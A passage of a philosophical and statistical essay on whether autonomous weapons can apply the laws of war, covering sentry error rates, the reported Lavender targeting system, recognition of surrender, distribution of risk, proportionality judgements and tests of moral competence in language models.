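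Guarini does not think these results support Dancy. Guarini distinguishes a total standard, which settles the matter whenever it applies, from a contributory standard, which always counts in one direction but can be outweighed. "Killing is wrong" fails as a total standard because of self-defence, but it can still hold as a contributory one. Guarini argues that the classifier's behaviour makes sense if killing always counts against an action, with a weight that varies from case to case. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* adds that people can hope to state such standards briefly enough to understand them.

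This middle position is plausible, and it would mean that morality can be partly codified. A programmer could list the considerations for and against firing. The list would not determine how much each consideration weighs in a new situation, so the rule would be incomplete and a machine would have to learn the weights.

The experiment provides much less evidence about whether a robot could find a proxy for innocence, because the network's inputs already distinguished killing from allowing to die and specified when innocent lives were saved. A robot sentry would instead receive an image of a man walking through mud, without being told whether he was innocent. Briggs criticises both Guarini's and Arkin's work for assuming that the morally important facts are already available to the machine.

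Later networks learned from far more examples, but people still had to describe each situation for them. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presents Delphi, a system trained on people's moral judgements. Delphi coped well with new situations, recognising that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. However, someone had already put each situation into words. A manufacturer offering a sentry trained on examples should therefore have to show what input the machine received in tests. If people had already labelled the figures in the images as armed, wounded or surrendering, the tests did not show whether the machine could recognise these conditions itself, which is the hardest part of the job.

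## Measuring target errors and comparing them with soldiers' errors

Suppose a manufacturer truthfully advertises that its robot sentry flags 95 per cent of combatants as targets and only 3 per cent of other people. A commander would also need to know how common combatants are among the people who walk past to work out how many of those flagged will really be combatants. The same robot can be reliable at a post where combatants are common but dangerous where they are rare, because most of the people it flags there may not be combatants.

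### One sentry at two posts

Suppose 10,000 people pass the sentry beside a village road, and 200 of them are combatants. The sentry flags 190 of the 200. It also flags 294 of the other 9,800 people, a false positive rate of 3 per cent. Only about 39 per cent of the 484 people it flags are combatants, so if it fired at all of them, most of the people it shot would be non-combatants.

At the abandoned trench, 9,500 of the 10,000 people are combatants. The same sentry flags 9,025 of them and 15 of the 500 civilians, so about 99.8 per cent of the people it flags are combatants. This share is higher because there are far fewer civilians to flag by mistake, not because the robot has improved.

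Let p be the proportion of combatants among the people who pass (the base rate), d the proportion of combatants that the sentry flags, and f the proportion of other people that it flags. The proportion of flagged people who are combatants is then dp / (dp + f(1 − p)). When p is small, false positives can outnumber correct flags even if f is also small.

A single accuracy figure does not show this. The sentry classifies 9,696 of the 10,000 people on the village road correctly, so its maker could call it 97 per cent accurate. But a machine that never flagged anybody would be 98 per cent accurate. *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (Robbins, 2021) makes the same point about software for finding terrorists and explains two more useful measures. Precision is the proportion of flagged people who really are targets, and recall is the proportion of targets that the software flags. Improving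 one usually makes the other worse.

Even a precision of 99.8 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because the sentry at the trench still flags 3 per cent of the civilians who pass, as it does in the village. Some combatants are not liable to attack either. If one in a hundred of the combatants it flags is trying to surrender, it flags about 90 more people it must not shoot, six times the number of civilians it flags.

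To be right about nine in ten of the people it flags in the village, the sentry could wrongly flag only about 21 of the 9,800 others, a false-positive rate of about 0.2 per cent instead of 3 per cent. Showing that the rate is this low takes a large test. If the sentry watches 1,500 typical villagers and flags none of them, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.2 per cent. Flagging none of 50 villagers would show only that the rate is probably below 6 per cent.

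Testers also need to know whether an error rate is per person or per sighting. If the sentry had an independent 3 per cent chance of flagging a farmer each time he walked past, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of flagging him at least once in 100 walks. If its mistakes come from something constant, such as his coat, it may flag him every time and never flag his neighbour.

### An enemy who adapts

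The village figures hold only if fighters keep dressing and behaving as they did during the tests. Miller's first obstacle to finding good proxies is that terrorists and spies are few and adapt, which makes these figures worse in two ways.

At fixed error rates, the rarer the targets are, the more innocent people a detector flags for each target it finds. Robbins uses a high estimate of 100,000 terrorists worldwide, or fewer than one person in 70,000. A detector with the sentry's error rates would flag more than 2,000 innocent people for each terrorist it found.

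Disguise lowers the detection rate. Suppose the fighters near the village work out how the sentry identifies them and change into farm clothes. The sentry now flags only 40 per cent of them but still flags 294 other people, so its precision falls to about 21 per cent. The army might then set it to flag people on weaker evidence. If this raised the detection rate to 80 per cent and the false-positive rate to 10 per cent, precision would fall again, to about 14 per cent. The army would find more fighters but endanger more than three times as many villagers.

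| Situation | Combatants among 10,000 people | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village road | 200 | 190 | 294 | 39% |
| Abandoned trench | 9,500 | 9,025 | 15 | 99.8% |
| Village road after fighters change their dress | 200 | 80 | 294 | 21% |
| Village road after the sentry's owners lower its standard of evidence | 200 | 160 | 980 | 14% |

Real targets adapt in this way. Robbins describes how terrorists switched to prepaid phones and traded SIM cards after learning that security services were monitoring their phones. Researchers have also found that wearing a certain printed sign could stop one algorithm from classifying someone as a person.

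However, some disguises make it harder for the enemy to fight. A fighter who leaves his rifle at home to fool the sentry cannot fire it at the trench. A proxy is therefore harder to evade if it is something the enemy needs in order to fight, such as a tank, than if it is a jacket or a pattern of phone calls. Either way, a test result is only reliable until the enemy has had time to react. A commander needs a way to notice when that has happened, such as checking whether the system is flagging fewer targets even though the number of attacks has not fallen.

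### The reported error rate of Lavender

The best-known error rate for a real targeting system comes from Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported that the Israeli army had used a system of that name to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. It reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people, and the army knew that it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Lavender is not an autonomous robot, because people approved and carried out the attacks. One officer, however, said that they spent only about 20 seconds on each target. If the report is accurate, the army used non-moral proxies on a very large scale to decide whom to attack.

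The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain the reported method in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). The software starts with data about a few confirmed militants, such as their calls, movements and payments. It measures how closely everyone else's data resemble theirs and gives each person a score from 1 to 100. The army can then choose a threshold and treat everyone above it as a target. This kind of learning uses confirmed militants but no confirmed civilians, so somebody has to check separately how often the software flags civilians, because the training data cannot show it.

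The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a reprint of Abraham's investigation, reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers general approval to use Lavender's lists.

The 10 per cent is therefore a proportion of the people Lavender flagged, not of Gaza's civilians. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* calls it a "false positive rate", which statisticians use to mean the proportion of civilians wrongly flagged. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, and +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that the army listed 47,653 people as active militants, about 2 per cent of the population. If Lavender had wrongly flagged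 10 per cent of everyone else, that would be about 225,000 people. If 10 per cent of its 37,000 flags were wrong, that is about 3,700 people, or roughly one non-militant in 600. On those figures, Lavender was much better than the imagined sentry at sparing civilians, though it still put thousands of them on a list of targets.

Even the figure of 3,700 is only a rough estimate, because the army changed the threshold. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the army attacked people with lower scores on days when it did not have enough targets. The list reached 37,000 names at its peak, and a sample taken at one threshold cannot show how many names were wrong at another.

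It is also unclear what counted as an error. One source asked whether an unpaid helper or a former member was a Hamas operative. Another said that the training data included civil defence workers, which would make Lavender more likely to flag other people with similar phone records. The sample measured only whether people belonged to Hamas. If a militant had given his phone to his brother, the army could bomb the brother's house even though Lavender had been right about the militant. The 10 per cent figure also excludes relatives and neighbours killed in attacks on correctly identified militants.

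The Israeli army (IDF) disputes most of this. Its statement (IDF 2024, last updated in October 2026) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. The IDF says that an entry can never be the sole basis for attacking someone, and that such tools reduce errors. In a reply to the Guardian, it also denied using any artificial intelligence that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. Neither document gives an error rate.

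The army's denial that it used prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military data science centre. According to the investigation, he described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, with a threshold for attack, and stressed that people made the final decisions. The army therefore probably had some kind of scoring system. The evidence for the 10 per cent figure and for how officers used the lists is weaker, because it comes from six unnamed intelligence officers.

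Later accounts have not provided an independent check. The documentary *NAZA* draws on interviews with 24 officers and soldiers (Daniels 2026, *NAZA review*), but Abraham co-directed it. Zlochin doubts that its witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe (2026, *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*). Woodcock and Rehak rely on the same journalism for much of their account. Human Rights Watch (2024) sent the army detailed questions in May 2024, had received no answer by September, and called for impartial investigations.

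### Recognising combatants and recognising surrender

A robot sentry would have to judge people mainly by sight, and armies publish little about how well their machines do this. One of the few public comparisons with soldiers is about tanks. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, while the Maven targeting system was right about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Machine vision has improved a lot since then, so the gap may have closed, but the effect of snow is still a good reason to test a sentry in the weather it will face. The Lieber Institute at West Point points out that poor light, movement and awkward camera angles, which are common in Gaza, make facial recognition software more likely to match a civilian to the wrong person.

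A machine could pass every test of telling soldiers from civilians and still shoot soldiers who have surrendered. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian machines several times. In May 2023, a soldier in a trench near Bakhmut pleaded with gestures to a drone that was attacking him. Its operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and it led him to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no Ukrainian infantry present. The brigade said one robot had blown up at their dugout and another was approaching when they held up a cardboard sign.

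In both cases, people controlled the machines and recognised the surrenders. The cases show that a camera can pick up enough for a human to understand that someone is surrendering, but they don't show that software could understand it. The soldier near Bakhmut had to improvise, and a detector trained on white flags and raised hands might have missed what he meant.

Publicised surrenders don't show how often human operators recognise surrender correctly. Units publicise the surrenders they accept, but a soldier whose signals an operator missed or ignored is probably dead and can't report the error. To measure error rates, an official would need staged trials in which some actors surrender in many ways, including ways the designers didn't anticipate, and others only pretend to surrender.

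One advantage of a robot is that it can wait to see whether raised hands are a trick while risking mainly itself, whereas a human guard would be risking his life. Its owners can therefore tell it to hold fire even when the evidence of surrender is quite weak, at least if no soldiers are close behind it. They will lose some robots to fake surrenders, but that is a much smaller loss than killing people who were sincerely surrendering.

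### Beating the soldiers

No sentry will be perfect, so someone has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable. Ronald Arkin, who built the ethical governor, thinks robots only have to do better than soldiers. He argued in a 2009 book that soldiers often break the laws of war, so machines that broke them less often would be an improvement (Schieman, 2024, *LAWS and the Law*). Robots lack anger and fear, and they might also have better sensors and be more cautious than people about harming bystanders.

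Arkin relied partly on a US Army mental health survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq in 2006. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. More than a third of each group would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. About 10 per cent admitted to mistreating non-combatants by unnecessarily damaging their property or hitting or kicking them.

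These figures are disturbing, but the survey did not measure how often troops shot someone they had mistaken for a combatant. Whether or not a soldier respects civilians, he may identify them correctly or mistake a camera for a gun. Comparing the 10 per cent who admitted mistreatment with the 10 per cent of Lavender's flags that were reportedly wrong would therefore be meaningless.

Nobody has a good false-positive rate for soldiers to use in the calculation in place of the robot's. To work one out, an army would need to know how many civilians its soldiers saw and correctly left alone, which armies do not record. It would also need to identify the dead reliably, often with only the word of the people who shot them. Counts of civilian deaths are no substitute. The +972 article puts the civilian share of Gaza's dead at 83 per cent or more, but that includes people who died because they were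 near a target, not because the army mistook them for militants.

Staged trials would help compare guards with robots, because both could face the same actors in the same light. But guards would probably do better in a trial than in battle, because they know that nobody will shoot back. The robot may also do better, if the actors behave as its designers expected. A small difference in their results would therefore be weak evidence of which would make fewer errors in battle.

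Schieman makes a different objection. Soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires, and Schieman thinks this understanding matters morally even when they use it badly. It is also a reason to expect soldiers to cope with situations that no trial included.

B., the officer who used Lavender, trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which supports Arkin's point about emotion. But B. also said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This counts against Arkin, because a machine without anger can still make it easier for people to order more attacks.

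### Who bears the risk

Comparing the total number of mistakes ignores who suffers from them. Simpson and Müller illustrate this with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves the risk for everyone, and 20 die. Another almost removes the risk for 19 million people but multiplies it by five for the remaining million, and 11 die. The second policy saves more lives, but the million can reasonably complain that it made other people safer by putting them in more danger.

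Armed robots seem to resemble the second policy, because one country's soldiers stay safe at home while civilians in the other country face the machines. Simpson and Müller reply that the complaint depends on what those civilians would face otherwise. In a war, the alternative to robots is human soldiers, who also kill civilians. They compare the robots to a dam that might burst but protects a valley from worse floods. If the people below are less likely to drown with the dam than without it, they have reason to accept it, even though it is a new danger and people elsewhere are safer still.

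Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. A civilian's risk of being wrongly killed by a force that includes robots must be lower than the risk from an all-human force, and it must be as low as the technology allows. They reject the idea that an army may put enemy civilians in more danger to protect its own soldiers. If both conditions are met and a robot still kills a civilian, they think nobody may be to blame, just as nobody may be to blame when an exceptional flood destroys a well-built bridge.

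At the village road, the sentry would wrongly shoot 3 per cent of civilians if it fired at everyone it flagged. If human guards wrongly shot 20 of the 9,800 civilians, or about 0.2 per cent, the sentry would fail the first condition badly. At the trench, guards shooting in the dark might kill 25 of the 500 civilians. The sentry would kill 15, so it would meet the first condition. It would still fail the second if its makers could reduce that number further, for instance by having it shout a warning first.

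Simpson and Müller think the robots most likely to pass are those that would work where civilians rarely go, such as underwater or in the air, or that would attack objects with a distinctive shape and heat signature, such as tanks. The enemy also cannot easily do without such targets. But a tank crew can surrender, so even a robot that attacks only tanks would need to recognise surrender.

### What an average can hide

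Simpson and Müller's test also accounts for how often an army uses a weapon, which the error rate per attack does not. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that more precise weapons can lead to more deaths because armies use them more. The Israeli army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel's article is an opinion piece, and it also blames the government's wish for destruction. But greater use can outweigh greater precision. If an army halves the proportion of attacks that are mistaken and makes five times as many attacks, it makes two and a half times as many mistakes. Its error rate per attack would fall while r2 rose. To estimate r2 in advance, officials have to predict how often commanders will use the robot as well as how often it will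 be wrong.

The test treats the enemy's civilians as a single group, which is a weakness. Suppose human guards would wrongly shoot 98 of the village's 9,800 civilians, or 1 per cent, with the victims spread evenly among them. A better sentry wrongly shoots only 60 civilians, but all of them are among the 300 hunters who wear camouflage. Fewer civilians are shot in total, yet a hunter's risk has risen from 1 per cent to 20 per cent. This is Lenman's objectionable policy again, with the hunters in place of the unlucky million. Software often works worse for some groups. Robbins cites a 2018 study in which commercial face-analysis systems misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but only 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The first condition should therefore apply to each group that testers can identify, not only to civilians on average.

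Robots that run the same software also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. If an aid agency hands out green coats that look like uniforms, only some human guards will be fooled, and guards may warn one another. A hundred robot sentries with the same software are likely to be fooled at once. Lavender's training data could have had a similar effect, since a single decision to include civil defence workers would have influenced scores throughout Gaza. A good average in past tests does not rule this out, so an army should deploy a few robots before it deploys hundreds.

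Shared software can also make mistakes easier to correct. One update can correct the mistake about green coats in every sentry, whereas officers would have to retrain soldiers unit by unit. But this works only if someone investigates the deaths and recognises them as mistakes. IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, argues that armies should keep assessing such systems after each operation and that the Israeli army does not appear to be trying to learn from its strikes. The army says that it thoroughly examines exceptional incidents. But if a system is routinely wrong about one person in ten, the army may never treat those mistakes as exceptional, and so may not examine them thoroughly.

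The last difficulty is deciding what to compare the robot with. Simpson and Müller compare robots with an all-human army, but Ukraine's remotely controlled robots already keep soldiers out of the trench and leave the decision to shoot with a person. If a remotely controlled robot would kill fewer civilians than an autonomous one, their second condition seems to require the army to use the remotely controlled one wherever the radio link works. An autonomous sentry does well enough only if, at its particular post and against the enemy it faces there, it puts every identifiable group of protected people at less risk than any practical alternative would. The imagined sentry could not meet this standard on the village road. At the trench, it might meet the standard for the few civilians who pass, but its maker would still have to show that it can recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender.

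## Judging necessity and proportionality across a whole war

Suppose a robot could always correctly identify combatants, civilians and people trying to surrender. An enemy machine-gunner opens fire on the robot's platoon from the top floor of a block of flats, and six residents are sheltering on the floor below. The robot has a rocket that would kill all seven. It still has to judge whether it needs to kill the gunner and whether six civilian deaths would be too many.

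As Heller (2023) points out, applying the principle of proportionality requires estimating the civilian harm and the military advantage, then judging whether the harm is excessive. Armies already have methods for estimating civilian harm, and engineers could program these into a robot. Military advantage is harder to estimate. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons, wrote in 2013 that machines were unlikely to assess it robustly in the near future. Arkin's ethical governor left that assessment to people.

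Machines have improved enormously since 2013, but that alone does not answer Miller's objection, which concerns the principles of necessity and proportionality themselves.

### How the principles depend on one another

Miller reads the principle of discrimination broadly, as forbidding both the deliberate killing of civilians and exposing them to unnecessary risks that are foreseeable and avoidable. Whether a risk is unnecessary depends on whether the attack is militarily necessary. Proportionality also depends on necessity, because it weighs civilian deaths against the importance of the military end.

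In the case of the flats, if the platoon has to cross the street under the gunner's fire to rescue a unit about to be overrun, killing him is probably necessary. But if the platoon can go round the block, killing him is unnecessary, and so is the risk to the residents. Firing the rocket would then also breach the principle of discrimination, although nothing about the gunner or the residents is different. A robot could therefore know everything about the people in the building and still not know whether firing would comply with the principle.

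Miller grants in a footnote that the ban on intentionally killing innocent civilians is arguably independent of the other principles. He says this does not affect his argument, but it means a robot can obey the ban without knowing anything about the war, simply by never aiming at civilians. The principles depend on one another only when an attack on a combatant endangers someone else.

### What would count as winning

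An attack is necessary only in relation to some end, and military ends form a series in which each serves the next. Miller gives the example of an army that needs to bomb a munitions dump to win a battle, and to win the battle to win the war. An attack is strictly necessary if it is the only means to its end. More often, it is an effective means with no obviously better alternative. How much bombing the dump matters depends on how much winning the battle would contribute to winning the war.

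Miller argues that nobody can fully specify what winning a war means until it is under way. It might mean driving the enemy out of the country or devastating the enemy's cities. In the Second World War, American leaders decided very late to drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Politicians, military planners, scientists and aircrews all helped work out what victory would mean. A programmer cannot enter victory as a goal the way they can enter a destination into a self-driving car.

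The vagueness of victory is a good reason not to let a machine decide what a war is for. But armies seldom order anyone to "win the war". They order a company to hold a bridge until Friday, a goal about as specific as a destination. For a robot at the bridge, the vagueness of victory matters only if it changes what the robot should do there, for example because the government has decided to negotiate and no longer needs the bridge.

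### Bombing a town or taking it on foot

Reasons from outside a single engagement can override a rule that works well within it, and Miller gives examples at several levels of command. A soldier may want to advance to help a comrade under heavy fire when the company needs to retreat. Permissive rules of engagement may help an army win firefights but make large-scale civilian casualties more likely. Generals may want to win a civil war by means so destructive that politicians could not make a lasting peace afterwards.

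Miller also describes an army that can win a battle either by bombing from the air or by taking and holding the ground without bombing. Bombing kills more civilians in this battle, but it may kill so many enemy soldiers before they retreat that fewer civilians die in later battles. Miller gives no figures for these deaths.

| Tactic | Civilians killed in this battle | Civilians killed in later battles | Total |
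|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Ground assault | 15 | 60 | 75 |

A robot programmed to minimise civilian deaths in the present battle would choose the ground assault, which kills 15 instead of 40. Over the whole war, however, bombing leads to fewer deaths, 60 instead of 75.

A machine could make this choice if a programmer told it to use the totals, but the figures for later battles are forecasts of what the enemy will do. Suppose the assault leads to 60 later deaths if the retreating enemy regroups, and otherwise to 20, the same as bombing. If p is the probability that the enemy regroups, the expected total for the assault is 15 + 20 + 40p. This is more than the 60 expected from bombing only if p is above 0.625. An army that thinks regrouping is 60 per cent likely should expect the assault to kill fewer people, but at 65 per cent it should expect bombing to kill fewer. Nobody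 can estimate an enemy's intentions that precisely, and a commander who already wants to bomb can easily settle on the higher figure.

Even perfect forecasts would not settle whether either tactic is permissible, because the totals show only which one kills fewer civilians. If the army could go round the town and still win, neither tactic would be necessary. Even 15 deaths may be excessive if the town has little military value, but 60 may not be if taking it would end the war. The totals also leave out soldiers' deaths. Comparing them means treating civilian deaths as interchangeable, though the people being bombed could object that they are dying to make other towns safer.

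*Reflections on "Incidental Harm"* (2018) reports agreement that the legal assessment should cover something between a single strike and a whole military campaign. The legal test is therefore less demanding than Miller's moral principle, because applying it doesn't require judging the entire war. But somebody still has to decide which strikes count as part of the attack. Suppose an army plans to destroy a radio mast, a bridge and a fuel depot in one night to cut off a garrison. A robot with information only about the mast might calculate that destroying it would bring little advantage, and refuse a lawful attack. If the commander then cancelled the other two strikes, destroying the mast might no longer bring any advantage, and the robot would need that information too.

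### The same principle in a different setting

Miller's last obstacle, that general principles need adjusting to each setting, applies within war as well as between war and policing. Miller argues that what proportionality requires changes from one war to another, and even during a single war, as weapons and tactics change. In a city, for example, enemy fighters may use buildings as cover while the attacker's explosives damage a wide area. Whether using those explosives is proportionate depends partly on what is morally at stake in the battle, as particularists would expect.

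A fixed limit on civilian deaths would avoid the need for adjustment, but it would be too crude. Miller writes that the Israeli army in Gaza seems to be using systems that follow a crude and extremely permissive numerical version of proportionality, which can put tens of civilians at extreme risk for each militant targeted. He cites no source for this, but his objection to crude numbers is sound whether or not the claim is true. A limit of ten civilians per combatant would allow as many deaths for an army cook as for a general. Separate limits for cooks and generals would be better, but would still allow too many deaths if the general was about to order a surrender. Jarna Petman, a legal scholar whom Heller cites, rejects all such limits because proportionality depends too much on context.

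### Following many laws at once

Schieman finds similar difficulties by asking what it takes to follow the laws of war. One is that these laws include very different kinds of rules. Some rules are so concrete that anyone who understands them knows how to apply them, as with a computer instruction to write 0 when the value is 1. Others, such as "treat people with respect", are abstract, and people have to work out many narrower rules from them. Rules can also require, permit or forbid an action. People tell these kinds apart without much thought, but a programmer has to represent the differences explicitly.

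The meanings of words also shift. One treaty article requires armed forces to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets, the article could restrict them heavily or hardly at all. People judge what is reasonable partly by social norms, which vary between communities.

Schieman calls the remaining difficulty global reasoning, which means reading each law in the light of other laws, past cases and the situation. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination in wartime, which nobody could learn from that sentence alone. Laws can also conflict with orders. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency wars, rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers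 to fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving medical care, because insurgents used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. A robot with perfect identification could correctly identify two wounded men and a crate of rifles in a car, but it would still have to decide whether the purpose of protecting medical vehicles outweighed the permission to fire.

Schieman is partly sympathetic to the reply that a robot need only behave as the law requires, whether or not it represents the law. But a machine that learned from examples of lawful conduct might learn only that it should not target civilians other things being equal, whereas the law forbids this absolutely. Nobody could be sure, because nobody can see exactly what such a machine has learned. Designers could add a written prohibition that overrides whatever the machine has learned. This would work for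 the ban on targeting civilians but not for proportionality, because there is no absolute rule to write down.

Schieman also says that such machines perform badly on cases unlike their training examples. That was a fair description soon after the release of ChatGPT, but newer models are much better at unfamiliar tasks. Schieman does not claim that any of the three difficulties is unsolvable, since humans manage to follow laws.

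### Whether a machine could weigh the principles together

Miller says that the principles depend on one another in a way that no algorithm could express, but he offers little argument for this. Computers often work with quantities that depend on one another. Weather forecasting programs, for example, calculate wind, pressure and temperature together because each affects the others.

A simple program could do the same with the principles of war by comparing whole plans. Let c be the number of civilians a plan is likely to kill, and let a be its military advantage. The program rejects a plan as unnecessary if another plan offers at least as much advantage and kills fewer civilians. It rejects a plan as disproportionate if c is greater than L(a), the largest number of civilian deaths that the advantage could justify. In the case of the flats, c is 6 for firing the rocket. If smoke grenades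 would get the platoon across the street just as well without killing anyone, the program rejects the rocket. If there are no smoke grenades and no other way across, it compares 6 with L(a).

The program can handle the interdependence of necessity and proportionality because it takes account of both, but someone has to supply a and L(a). How much it matters that the platoon crosses the street depends on what is happening elsewhere. How many deaths a crossing could justify is a moral question that cannot be answered with information about the street. Miller's argument is therefore stronger when he combines interdependence with the changing ends of war and the enemy's responses, as he does in the 2019 article.

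Elliot Winter, another legal scholar, proposes measuring civilian harm and military advantage in lives, by comparing the civilians an attack would kill or injure with the deaths and injuries it would prevent. Heller replies that the harm and the advantage are often too different for this. An attack might destroy a tank and kill its four soldiers, but also wreck infrastructure that civilians depend on. Someone could convert both into lives, but choosing the conversion rate would be a moral judgement.

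### How well people judge proportionality

Heller thinks that people are no better than machines at these judgements, and some evidence suggests that people are unreliable at them. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested how legal and moral experts, military officers and laypeople apply the proportionality principle. The sample included 289 academics from 11 countries and 234 officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, where one of the researchers works. *Unreliable Protection* reports that the experts and officers, unlike the laypeople, responded well to the factors that ought to matter, but that neither group came reasonably close to agreement. A later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that this casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance about how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

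The disagreement among officers in *Unreliable Protection* weakens the objection that a robot would fall short of human judgement, since officers also fall short of one another's. But it also means that programmers have no agreed values of L(a) to give the robot. If they trained it on one colonel's answers, it would apply that colonel's limits, which many other officers would think wrong. The disagreement does not show that all the officers were guessing, because some of them may have been right.

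### What commanders can decide beforehand

Junior soldiers do not judge the whole war either. A private who is told to hold a trench usually does not know how much the trench matters, and relies on officers who do. Miller himself says that commanders judge necessity at different levels. The commander of a bomber decides whether to attack a munitions factory near civilians, while a president decides whether to use atomic bombs. If an army can divide these judgements among people, it could give a robot only the ones a private makes.

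A commander could decide how important the trench is, where the robot may fire and for how long. The commander could also forbid any attack likely to harm a civilian. The robot would then not need to weigh proportionality, because an attack with no expected civilian harm cannot cause excessive civilian harm. In the simple program, c is 0 and L(a) is never less than 0, so the robot does not need to know a. *Warfare* (2026) states that a machine could not lawfully be used unless it understood context in terms of the appropriate use of force. That seems too strict for a robot with such narrow orders, since its commander has already interpreted most of the context.

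Proportionality also matters less where civilians rarely go, as Heller says of missile defence and attacks on submarines. More precise weapons help too, since a charge that kills only the person it hits endangers nobody else. Heller adds that a very important target, such as Osama bin Laden, makes the judgement easy because only massive civilian harm would be excessive. This last case is less reassuring, because the judgement is easy only if somebody has valued the target correctly, and a mistake could kill a great many people.

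Miller could reply that a private also notices when an order no longer makes sense. Suppose the order is to hold a bridge until Friday, and a ceasefire begins on Thursday. A private may hear about it on the radio or see enemy soldiers putting down their weapons, and ask an officer what to do. A robot needs someone to update its orders, or the ability to recognise that they are out of date. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that an autonomous system may operate where communications are cut off and act faster than a commander can intervene. The commander's advance judgement is therefore safest when it covers a short time and a small area, and the robot stops firing when that time ends.

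If identification really were perfect, the tasks would divide roughly as follows.

| Task | What a commander can settle beforehand | Suitable for a robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down missiles over open sea | The type of target and the area | Yes |
| Hold an abandoned trench for one night | The trench's importance, the area, the time limit and a ban on harming civilians | Yes |
| Guard a village road | The same, although the robot would often have to hold fire | Yes, if the soldiers behind it can accept the extra danger |
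| Stop a gunner in an occupied block of flats | Little, because the importance of killing him may change within minutes | No |
| Choose between bombing a town and assaulting it | Little, because the choice depends on later battles and the aims of the war | No |

A commander could try to make attacking the machine-gunner a suitable task for the robot by authorising it to kill up to two civilians for each gunner. The robot could follow that order, but the commander would have accepted those deaths in advance, without knowing who the civilians would be or whether killing the gunner would matter. An officer who decides at the time may also decide badly, and another officer might well disagree, but that officer can at least ask whether the platoon still needs to cross the street.

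## Testing the moral judgement of language models and the robots they control

Miller argues mainly against machines that follow precise rules, such as the one about uniforms and rifles, in narrow tasks. Language models do not fit this description well, because they learn from a great deal of human writing, in which people call acts cruel, fair or cowardly, and can discuss situations that no programmer foresaw. Engineers have begun using them to control robots. If a language model controlled the perimeter sentry, it could describe the farmer in the old army coat as a civilian who is probably just cold, and give that as its reason for not firing.

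Such a sentry would avoid part of Miller's argument about physical features, because a language model can learn how people use words like "innocent", which already express moral judgements, without anyone defining them in physical terms. Miller could answer that the model has still only learned a correlation between descriptions of situations and what people tend to say about them. The sentry would then be relying on a proxy based on language, though a much richer one than the crude proxy based on coats and rifles.

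### Moral performance and moral competence

A high score on a moral quiz cannot settle this, because on both views a model trained on enough text will give mostly acceptable answers. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. Competence in this sense is close to recognising a moral property as such.

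Testing for competence is difficult partly because models are trained on the standard moral dilemmas and on what philosophers wrote about them, so a good answer may only be imitation. The roadmap calls for new cases designed to expose a model that only predicts what people want to hear, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham's UAB Reporter (2026). One involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, which a model relying on superficial resemblance might condemn as incest.

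Models can also be brittle. In one case the roadmap describes, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. Answers that change with the format don't seem to reflect a stable moral judgement, so testers need to repeat each case in several formats.

Context makes the task harder, because a competent model must tell which details of a case should change its answer. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week on which the lie is told makes no difference.

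The last difficulty is that people disagree about moral questions, both within and between cultures. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models' judgements of real-life dilemmas with people's. The models matched people where most people agreed, but where people were divided, the models did not reflect the range of opinion and drew on a narrower set of values. This matters more for proportionality, on which military officers disagree widely, than for shooting prisoners, which the laws of war forbid everywhere. A model might confidently give a commander a single limit on civilian deaths when officers would give many different limits.

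The philosopher Joshua May, who helped write the roadmap, does not believe current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might. The roadmap proposes tests rather than reporting results, so the evidence has to come from researchers who have tried parts of what it proposes.

### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

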